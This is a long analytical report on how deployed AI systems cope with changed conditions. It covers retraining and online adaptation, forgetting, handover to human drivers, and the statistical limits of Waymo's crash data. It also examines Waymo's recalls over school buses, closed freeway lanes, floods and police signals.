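Dasari's experiment probably makes retraining look more valuable than it usually is. He added artificial drift to the network and loan data too, and on the network data a model that was never retrained was right only 28.7 per cent of the time. That is far below chance, which suggests the added drift reversed many of the correct answers. Rahman and Tabassum's loan model, which faced only real changes, declined far more gently. Dasari also used a simple linear model and supplied each correct answer immediately. He expects the alarm policies to do worse when answers arrive late.

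### Learning during use

A system can also adjust its parameters after every case instead of waiting for a release, but it is then no longer a fixed model. In Dasari's runs, the choice of retraining policy made little difference to models that adapted this way. On the artificial data, a model that learned from each case averaged 77.4 per cent after the change without any full retraining, against 65.8 per cent for frozen models retrained on a schedule. Adding full retraining did not improve the adapting model.

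This result depends heavily on immediate answers. A lender could adjust its model every day, but frequent updates can't make old evidence recent.

Test-time adaptation avoids the need for correct answers by learning from the inputs alone. One method treats the model's own best guess as the right answer and trains on it. Another makes the model more decisive by reducing its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities:

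$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

If a vision system gives a snow-covered shape a 60 per cent chance of being a car and a 40 per cent chance of being a bin, $H$ is 0.67. Training that moves the prediction towards 100 per cent "car" reduces $H$ towards zero, even if the shape is not a car. This often helps when snow has only blurred the difference between familiar objects, because most of the model's guesses are still right.

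When many guesses are wrong, the model trains on its own errors, which makes the next guesses worse. Maharana and colleagues call this error accumulation. They also warn that repeated updates can erase abilities that developers had validated in the original model. Updating works even less well under concept drift, because the model's guesses follow the old rule and each update reinforces it. Some methods limit the damage by changing only a few parameters or by periodically restoring some parameters to their original values.

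### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network that learns something new may lose an older ability, because both depend on the same parameters. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A carmaker that retrains a detector only on snow could make it worse in sunshine. Training on old and new examples together reduces the risk, but the developer must still have the old data.

Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, measured forgetting in a simulated robot that moved through five environments. They updated one version with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added parameters. After this version adapted to the fifth environment, its success rate in the earlier ones had fallen by 18.2 percentage points. Over the whole sequence, the success rate fell by more than 5 points on 34.7 per cent of earlier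 tasks. A developer who tested only the newest environment after each update would have missed these declines.

### What a certified update guarantees

*Provably Safe Model Updates* proposes a way to rule out some forgetting in advance. It finds a range for each parameter. As long as every parameter stays within its range, the model keeps a chosen property, such as 90 per cent accuracy on the old task. If later training moves a parameter outside its range, the method moves it back to the nearest permitted value.

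Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, currently set to 2, and raises an alarm when its output, $wx$, exceeds 5. An old example with $x = 3$ should raise the alarm. If the method lets $w$ vary from 1.8 to 2.3, the output for this example stays between 5.4 and 6.9, so the answer remains correct. If updating on new data would raise $w$ to 2.6, the method sets it to 2.3.

In a real network, the method tracks such ranges through every layer. It also corrects for the limited number of test examples. With 1,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the correction is about 3.9 percentage points, so certifying 90 per cent accuracy requires a worst-case accuracy of at least 93.9 per cent on the sample.

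The certificate covers only the old task and only the property the developer chose. Either updating the system or leaving it unchanged can satisfy the certificate and still fail on the new task. If the property is average accuracy, performance on a rare but dangerous case can collapse while the average stays steady. After concept drift, the certificate preserves old answers that are now wrong.

The guarantee can also restrict the model too much for it to learn a new task well. In one test on handwritten digits, the basic method reached only 20 per cent accuracy on the second task. Accuracy rose to 73 per cent when researchers used a sample of that task in advance to choose which parameters could change. A carmaker could collect such a sample before entering a new city, but not before an unexpected change. The ranges also become loose in deep networks, which can leave the early layers almost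 unable to change. The experiments used small image networks and the final layers of text classifiers, so the method is still far from certifying a car's vision system.

### Tests in driving and defence

SAGE learns from the moments when an expert takes over. Hu and colleagues trained it on one simulated route and then moved it to another with different roads and new vehicles such as fire engines. Its success rate fell less than those of two other learning systems and recovered faster. However, the expert on the second route was a driving program already trained on that route, which a car facing an unforeseen change would not have. The test also ended on the second route, so it doesn't show whether SAGE could still drive the first.

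They then took traffic recordings from the driverless-car company Waymo and made the other vehicles behave more dangerously. In 100 test scenarios, SAGE still collided in 13.2 per cent of the altered versions, though this was far less than the 43.8 per cent for a standard learning method and 29.0 per cent for an earlier safety-oriented one.

In a physical test, a small indoor robot travelling at less than half a metre per second completed all 80 runs, 20 in each of four layouts. By the reasoning used earlier for test miles, 80 successes rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a failure rate above about 3.7 per cent, and only for those layouts. Hu and colleagues claim that SAGE supports continual adaptation in real-world navigation. The robot improved over nine rounds of practice on one task, but that is very different from learning on public roads.

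Singh and colleagues instead keep the neural network of military and rescue robots frozen and add a memory. When a robot succeeds at a slightly unfamiliar version of a known task, such as lifting a heavier shield, it records the situation and its actions, which it can later adapt to similar scenes. The parameters stay fixed but the robot's behaviour changes, so tests of the released version no longer fully describe how it behaves in the field.

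Six of the ten researchers work for Skylark Labs, the company developing the system. Their main result is that success on individual skills rose from 74.0 to 87.9 per cent after the robots stored new experience. Average success on complete tasks across five physical platforms rose only from 65.8 to 68.0 per cent. Singh and colleagues say that the two measures use different units and can't be combined. Even so, it is hard to see why such a large gain in skills would add so little to the tasks built from them. The paper also describes the 87.9 per cent inconsistently, as a result on the original test in one place and on the varied conditions in another.

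The same paper reports that accuracy on longer missions, such as searching for explosives, rose from 70.3 to 80.5 per cent, while a fixed policy's accuracy fell from 52.8 to 16.4 per cent. The difference is large, but the paper gives neither the number of mission trials nor confidence intervals, so it is unclear how strongly the result counts against fixed models.

The evidence on forgetting is clearer. In the simulated sequence, the memory system lost an average of 0.5 points on earlier environments, against 11.4 for LoRA. The researchers did not repeat this test on the physical robots. They also did not measure how often the system stores a wrong action as a success, which it could then keep reusing. None of the tests included an enemy trying to mislead the robot.

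### Handing control to a person

A person can use knowledge that the model lacks, but needs time to do so. To measure that time, researchers typically have participants read or watch a video while a simulated car drives itself, then sound an alarm and time the first deliberate steering or braking. Drivers commonly need a few seconds, and often longer if they were absorbed in another task. They touch the wheel before they have full control, because they still have to understand the scene.

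Suppose a car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour and its monitor detects a stopped lorry 100 metres ahead. Hard braking takes about 55 metres, which leaves the driver 45 metres, or 1.6 seconds, to react. A driver who needs five seconds hits the lorry. If the monitor detects the lorry at 200 metres, the same driver has 5.2 seconds and just manages to stop. The average reaction time is therefore a poor basis for design, because the drivers who crash are those who react most slowly.

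SAGE's results don't include the delay before a human driver takes over. In its equations, the expert's action replaces the model's in the same time step, and the experts in the driving simulations were computer programs. A human driver might prevent far fewer of the collisions, especially after frequent false alarms, because drivers who have dismissed many alarms are less likely to respond quickly to the next.

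People may also trust a machine too much to intervene, which psychologists call automation bias. A person may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Experiments in simulated cockpits have produced both errors. The evidence from military targeting and lending seems thinner, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

Distribution shift makes the bias more dangerous because people learn how much to trust a system under the old conditions. Suppose analysts independently check a tenth of a target recogniser's outputs and correct every error they find. If the model is wrong 2 per cent of the time, 1.8 per cent of its outputs are uncorrected errors. If the error rate rises to 20 per cent on new terrain and the analysts keep to their routine, that share rises to 18 per cent. They have little reason to check more if the model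 displays high confidence. Loan officers have a similar problem because the bad loans that would make them more suspicious come to light late.

A loan officer has time to study an application, but no one has time to approve each order from a trading system that sends 100 a second. Slowing the system to human speed would remove the reason for using it. People therefore have to control it beforehand, by setting order and loss limits that automatically stop the system when reached.

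### The cases for freezing and adapting

The result most favourable to freezing comes from Dasari's loan data. Frozen models that he retrained on a schedule averaged 70.4 per cent accuracy after the change, against 71.5 per cent for a model that learned from every loan without full retraining. A lender using the frozen models would lose about one percentage point of accuracy but could test each version before release. Testing matters because an update can make a model forget what it learned earlier, and some updates to driving systems have failed on the road.

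The strongest result for adapting comes from Dasari's network data, where the model had to recognise malicious traffic. After the change, the version that learned from every case, again without full retraining, was right 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with 84.4 per cent for frozen models updated only at scheduled releases. When a change does this much damage, waiting for the next release leads to many more errors.

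Both results assume that correct answers arrive immediately, but the three sectors differ most in how soon they arrive. A trading firm can learn from recent prices if automatic limits contain the damage from a bad adjustment. A lender gains little from daily learning because even its most recent complete loan outcomes are old. Carmakers can label new images within days, so frequent, tested releases could give them much of the benefit of adaptation without letting each car learn separately. Armed forces have the greatest need to adapt and often the least reliable feedback. An enemy who knows that a system learns in the field could also stage events to corrupt what it learns.

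## Crash statistics from driverless fleets

Driverless taxis encounter unplanned changes on real streets, and their crash records show the results. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the largest public record with known mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo, they had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury. The rate of injury crashes was 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

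The 95 per cent figure is based on few crashes. Going by Waymo's percentages, human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes, and its own cars had three. With so few, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent. The count may also rise, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and can't always get one before it publishes. The figure for all injuries is much more certain, because Waymo's cars had about 180 such crashes, against more than 1,000 for human drivers. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison, which is consistent with the earlier calculation of test miles.

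The total also combines many software versions, so it could hide a recent decline in safety. If the injury rate had doubled over the latest 50 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82 to 79 per cent. Subtracting the totals that Waymo (2026) published for the period up to March from those up to June gives a rough check. If the method stayed the same, the cars had 80 to 85 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in those three months, so there is no sign of a decline.

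### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo uses police crash records and traffic volumes from the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. About 32 per cent of injury crashes in the US go unreported to police, so Waymo divides the recorded human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 per cent. It does not make this correction for serious injuries.

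It then adjusts for place, because crashes are more common in dense districts. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is

$$0.75 \times 6 + 0.25 \times 2 = 5.0$$

A fleet with 1 injury crash per million miles is then 80 per cent below the benchmark instead of 64 per cent.

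The adjustment is reasonable, but in some cities the result depends heavily on it. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a simpler benchmark in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. They compared Waymo with human drivers across each whole urban area, again excluding freeways, and did not add unreported human crashes. Instead, they read the crash reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

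The table gives injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's figures run to June 2026, and Teoh and colleagues' cover 2021 to 2024.

| Area | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Human drivers, Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | Not studied |

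In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmark is about 45 per cent higher, roughly what the correction for unreported crashes would produce. In San Francisco it is more than five times as high, and most of the difference left after that correction probably comes from the adjustment for place. Waymo's claim of a 90 per cent reduction there therefore depends on that adjustment. In the comparison least favourable to Waymo, which uses the lower benchmark and Waymo's own count of every alleged injury, its cars still had 47 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

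Teoh and colleagues found 64 crashes of all severities in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent below the human rate of 4.06. The rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, where inconsistent reporting to the police may distort the comparison, according to Streetsblog USA (2026). In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but according to Collision Repair Mag this covers only about 555,000 miles, in which Waymo had two such crashes. The true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high.

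About half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy in empty cars too, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed were also 82 per cent rarer.

A more basic limit is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Beating that average improves public safety, but a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be a harder test, and nobody has good mileage figures for them.

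### Who has the mileage

Waymo's main peer-reviewed study is Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. It divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's current figures use the same methods, so their agreement with the study does not independently confirm its results.

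Teoh and colleagues worked more independently, classifying the crashes themselves and taking human mileage from federal statistics. However, they took Waymo's mileage from Kusano and colleagues, because US law doesn't require operators to report it. An error in that mileage would affect both studies, though it would erase the 68 per cent gap only if Waymo had overstated its distance about threefold.

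Outsiders have too little mileage data to calculate comparable crash rates for other fleets. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and Amazon's Zoox do not. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, including crashes with a person supervising.

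Tesla is even harder to compare. It began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, after the IIHS study period, and at first kept an employee in each car who could intervene. The crash figures it has published for years mostly cover customers' cars, in which a driver supervises the software. They measure the driver and the software together, often on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets.

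Raw crash counts can be badly misleading. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes that California had recorded by 19 November 2026, but Waymo may also have driven most of the miles. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that such counts combine how often people report incidents, how widely a system is used and how often each use causes harm.

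Early crash rates in San Francisco differed widely between operators driving under the same conditions. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) reports about 14 crashes per million driverless miles for Waymo, including very minor ones, and about 60 for Cruise. Both records were short, at roughly a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. Still, Waymo's good record isn't evidence that another company's model is safe, even in the same city.

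Where mileage is missing, researchers can compare the mix of crash types instead. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort crash reports from all operators into the categories of a national sample of human crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share of driverless crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle, while for human drivers the two are equally common.

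The language model assigned the right crash type only 74 per cent of the time, but Jang checked the single-vehicle result against other fields in the reports and found that correcting the errors would strengthen it. The result for turning vehicles is less certain. Neither result shows how often a fleet crashes, because a fleet that crashed twice as often in every category would have the same mix of crash types. Most of the crashes involved Waymo and Cruise vehicles, so the data add little about Tesla.

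### New cities, bad weather and freeways

Waymo reports a city separately only once it has enough miles there for a statistical comparison. Atlanta first appeared in June 2026. Its injury record is already informative, with 87 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. Waymo has also had no serious crashes in the 8.6 million miles it has now driven there, but that does not yet show that it has fewer of them than human drivers. They would have had about 1.9 over the same distance, and a fleet no better than they are would have none about 15 per cent of the time.

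The rule is statistically sound, but it excludes a city from the published results when conditions there are newest to the model. Federal crash reports already include Waymo crashes in Miami, Dallas, Houston, Washington and several other cities that Waymo's comparison doesn't cover.

Waymo publishes no separate crash rates for rain, fog or darkness. It knows where its own cars have driven, but the human traffic data are annual averages, so there are no human crash rates for each condition to compare against. Teoh and colleagues found that 2 of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on wet roads and 26 in the dark. Without the miles driven in each condition, it is unclear from these counts whether the cars handle rain well or rarely drive in it.

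The US record includes no driving in snow, because the five areas it covers get hardly any. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. That record contains no direct evidence about how the cars would perform in a Toronto winter, and more miles in Phoenix would not provide any.

Service limits also remove difficult conditions from the record. The fleet drives only on roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) lists a related story about Waymo suspending its Atlanta service because its cars could not handle floods. Suspending service is a sensible fallback, but it prevents the fleet from adding crashes during a flood, while any crashes by people who keep driving count towards the human average.

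The size of this bias depends on the share of crashes due to bad weather. Suppose 5 per cent of human driving takes place in storms, where the crash rate is three times that in good weather. The average human crash rate is then $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 3 = 1.10$ times the good-weather rate. A fleet that drives exactly as well as people but stays parked during storms would appear 9 per cent safer. That is far too little to explain an 82 per cent reduction, but the reduction does not show how safely the fleet would drive in storms.

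The crash statistics have a clearer gap on freeways, because Waymo has few freeway miles and compares crash rates only on surface streets. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after they had entered construction zones, a problem that this comparison wasn't designed to detect.

### How much an old record counts in a new city

An insurer has to set a price before a fleet has much of a record in a city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, starts from credibility theory, which actuaries use to combine a customer's own short record with the average of a larger group. For a city,

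$$\text{estimate} = Z \times \text{own rate} + (1-Z) \times \text{average rate}, \qquad Z = \frac{m}{m+K}$$

Here $m$ is the distance driven in that city. The constant $K$ is larger when crash rates vary more within each city over time, and smaller when the cities' underlying crash rates differ more from one another.

Jang used 648 Waymo crashes of all severities in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The average was 5.59 per million miles, and the published weights imply that $K$ is about 56 million miles. Austin had 74 crashes in an estimated 7.29 million miles, a rate of 10.15. Its weight is $7.29/(7.29+56) = 0.115$, so the estimate is

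$$0.115 \times 10.15 + 0.885 \times 5.59 \approx 6.1$$

Austin's own record moves its estimate only slightly above the average. Phoenix's record, with 46.6 million miles, gets a weight of 0.455. A city's own record would need 56 million miles to get a weight of 0.5, and would get less than 0.02 after the first million.

The caution was probably justified for Austin. Jang had no monthly mileage for each city and therefore split Waymo's total among the cities according to their shares up to December 2025. But Austin's fleet was growing fast. Waymo's later figures imply that it drove about 10 million miles there in the first half of 2026, so the estimate of 7.29 million miles for the eleven months is almost certainly too low and the rate of 10.15 too high.

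In a new city, the formula gives nearly all the weight to the old record, but only because the insurer has nothing better. It doesn't test whether the new city resembles the old ones. Jang tries to correct this by comparing road layouts, population and past crashes by human drivers, and giving more weight to similar cities. By this measure, Boston is most like San Francisco and Denver is most like Austin.

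The forecast for Boston is 1.18 crashes per million miles, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.14 to 8.28. The top of that interval is almost 60 times the bottom, which is a very wide range for setting a price. The central figure also looks too low, since even Phoenix, which had the lowest rate of the four cities, had 2.90. The formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version, and adding the effect of the version most cars used would raise the forecast roughly sixfold.

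Jang also predicted the crash rate in each of the four cities from the other three. Allowing rates to differ between cities worked far better than assuming one common rate, but weighting cities by similarity brought no clear improvement. Jang's simulations suggest that even if similarity matters, detecting its benefit would take data from about twelve cities. With fewer, insurers and regulators have little evidence for deciding which existing driving data apply to a new place.

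### A low average with a repeated failure

A fleet can have an excellent average and still fail repeatedly in one rare condition. Suppose Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary driving, but 0.1 per cent of their miles pass through some unusual kind of roadworks. There, they are twenty times as dangerous as the average human driver, with 75.4 injury crashes per million miles. Their overall rate is

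$$0.999 \times 0.67 + 0.001 \times 75.4 \approx 0.74$$

which is still 80 per cent below the human rate of 3.77. At 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would drive 50,000 miles through such roadworks and have about four injury crashes there every three months. Human drivers with their usual crash rate would have less than one a year over the same distance. The cars would have to be more than 800 times as dangerous as people in the roadworks before the two overall rates were equal.

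Failures that happen not to cause a collision do not change the crash rate. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026, none of which caused a crash. To find such failures, an operator has to count how often its cars meet each condition and how often they mishandle it. Waymo's public crash data do not include these counts.

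## Recalls and investigations of driverless cars

Failures that barely affect a fleet's crash rate can still appear in recall reports and official investigations. In the US, manufacturers file recall reports describing the known incidents and the repair with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA also opens its own inquiries, and the separate National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected cases to establish their causes.

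Waymo filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. The company wrote the recall reports itself, but they contain enough dates and technical detail to trace what changed, what failed and whether the repair lasted.

### Uber and Cruise

Two earlier crashes strongly influenced how US authorities treat driverless cars. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The safety driver, whose job was to intervene, had been looking at a phone.

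In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. Its software misclassified the collision as an impact from the side, so the car pulled over and dragged her about 6 metres. Pulling over is normally a safe fallback, but here it made her injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

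### School buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and wait until the lights go off. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes led the software to treat a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

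The failure was therefore one of prediction, and Waymo's own change caused it. School buses and the feature for making way had not changed, but the feature now received different predictions. The ITF's example of brakes with a new hazard detector involves the same problem.

The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then continued. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such incidents. On 30 October, a company committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo finished the repair eight weeks after the first known case, and it took more than five of those weeks to decide to release the fix. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

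NHTSA opened an inquiry into the problem on 17 October because of media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Atlanta's public schools counted six violations from May onwards (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). If any of these happened before the August release, that release cannot be the only cause.

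Austin's school district counted 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one of them, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. GovTech reports that Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place, but the district replied that they were "clearly not working as intended". The district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school-bus hours. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to.

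Waymo filed the recall in December, after updating every car, but violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus picking up students and sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car.

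In this case the car had stopped, which was the safe response, but a person assisting it remotely gave a wrong answer that overrode the stop. The December recall had addressed a fault in prediction, and even a complete fix for that fault would not have prevented this violation.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. This could be because the fix was inadequate, because other faults produce the same behaviour, or because schools began to report more violations once the problem was well known. The January case is evidence that another fault caused at least one incident.

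Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can illegally pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first known case. The claim would be much more informative if Waymo also reported how many stopped buses its cars had encountered. By the reasoning used earlier for test miles, 3,000 encounters without a violation would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000.

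### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's robotaxis began using freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. This expanded their operational design domain to roads where crews close lanes at night or for a few hours, and a wrong turn can take a car towards workers at high speed.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into construction zones the following spring. In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs. The cars' perception systems failed to recognise the signs, and their map data apparently failed too, since the closures were planned and Waymo could have known about them in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received and responded to information about closures.

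On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software might not have recognised the construction zone, or might have put more weight on avoiding other hazards. The second would be a planning failure, because the car would have detected the cones and driven between them anyway. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS that his car sped up in a construction zone in May while police followed it.

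Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June to update their software. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a closed area. The first cars returned to freeways on 25 June, according to the recall report, though several news outlets date the return to July. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

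The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so Waymo did not blame a particular release, although it had done so with the school buses. The weakness may have been there for years and become dangerous only when Waymo started using its cars on a new kind of road, and a long record on city streets could not have revealed it.

Waymo's cars are not known to have entered closed freeway lanes again until October. They did so eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to AutoSpies, and three more cars did so on 9 November. The June repair had therefore either stopped working in some conditions or never covered them.

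Sources disagree on the dates of the November incidents. KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes a spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) as saying that three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. AutoSpies, working from Waymo's recall report, dates what may be the same incident to 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the recall report as saying that Waymo acted on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", and that the three-car entry happened a few days later.

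If there was only one such incident, 9 November seems the more likely date, because Waymo had no obvious reason to report a failure of its own precaution that hadn't happened. An entry on that date would mean that the precaution failed within three days. The total is eleven entries either way.

The DMV also cited an incident on 6 November, when police were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 so that crews could clear debris. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that a Waymo car tried to pass the patrol cars and officers had to block it with their vehicles. No map could have shown this obstacle, because the police created it on the spot and it was moving.

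On 11 November, the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from all California freeways. The order became public on 17 November (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

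Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed a second recall over closed lanes (26E086), which covered 4,488 vehicles. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), this was Waymo's whole driverless fleet. The company was still working on a repair when it announced the recall.

The two recalls describe 24 entries, 15 of them on three days. One car after another can enter the same closure because the cars all run the same software.

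### Flooded roads

In the flood case, the car detected the hazard but failed to carry out the fallback. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, slowed down, but still drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software could slow a car without stopping it when it detected such water on a faster road. Waymo narrowed the operating domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from roads likely to flood, and later recalled 3,791 vehicles. The restrictions were an interim remedy and were not enough. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

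### Hand signals from police

On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The software had recognised the signal but stopped applying it once the officer was out of sight. The failure was closer to one of prediction than of perception, because a human driver would assume that the officer was still there. Waymo updated its cars between mid-September and 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall followed on 19 November.

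### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a power cut put traffic lights out of action across much of San Francisco. Police1 notes that Waymo's cars stopped at the dead lights and in the middle of junctions. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that a surge in requests had delayed the answers. The main limit was therefore the capacity of the remote staff. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, about eight employees can handle the work. If a power cut makes each car send a request every five minutes, the same work takes 100 employees. A company that staffs for an ordinary day will have too few people when the whole fleet meets the same unfamiliar condition.

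### Tesla in poor visibility

A driver-assistance system relies on the person at the wheel as its fallback, so that person needs to be warned in time. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based system that steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. The agency knew of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which had killed a pedestrian. It set out to examine whether the system could detect when its cameras' view was no longer clear enough and respond appropriately.

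In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall, and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles. The inquiry covers both perception and the monitor that is supposed to detect when perception has become unreliable.

### Repairs and recurrences

The table compares Waymo's five problems. Repair time runs from the first known incident until the last car was updated.

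| Problem | What had changed | What failed | Repair time | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Waymo's prediction software | Prediction; later, remote help | 8 weeks | More violations; federal query in November 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | Freeways added to the service; temporary closures | Perception, map data and possibly the ranking of hazards | 11 weeks | Eleven more entries and a second recall |
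| Flooded roads | Heavy rain | The response to a hazard the car had detected | Same day for interim limits | Cars entered flooded streets again in May |
| Police hand signals | An officer directing traffic, then hidden from view | Keeping to an instruction | 26 weeks | No recurrence reported |
| Power cut | Dead traffic lights across a city | Capacity of remote help | Not reported | Not reported |

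Three of the five problems came back after a remedy, though not necessarily from the same cause as before, as the January bus incident shows. An engineer can correct one cause of a behaviour and leave others in place, and a test based on the first incidents will then pass.

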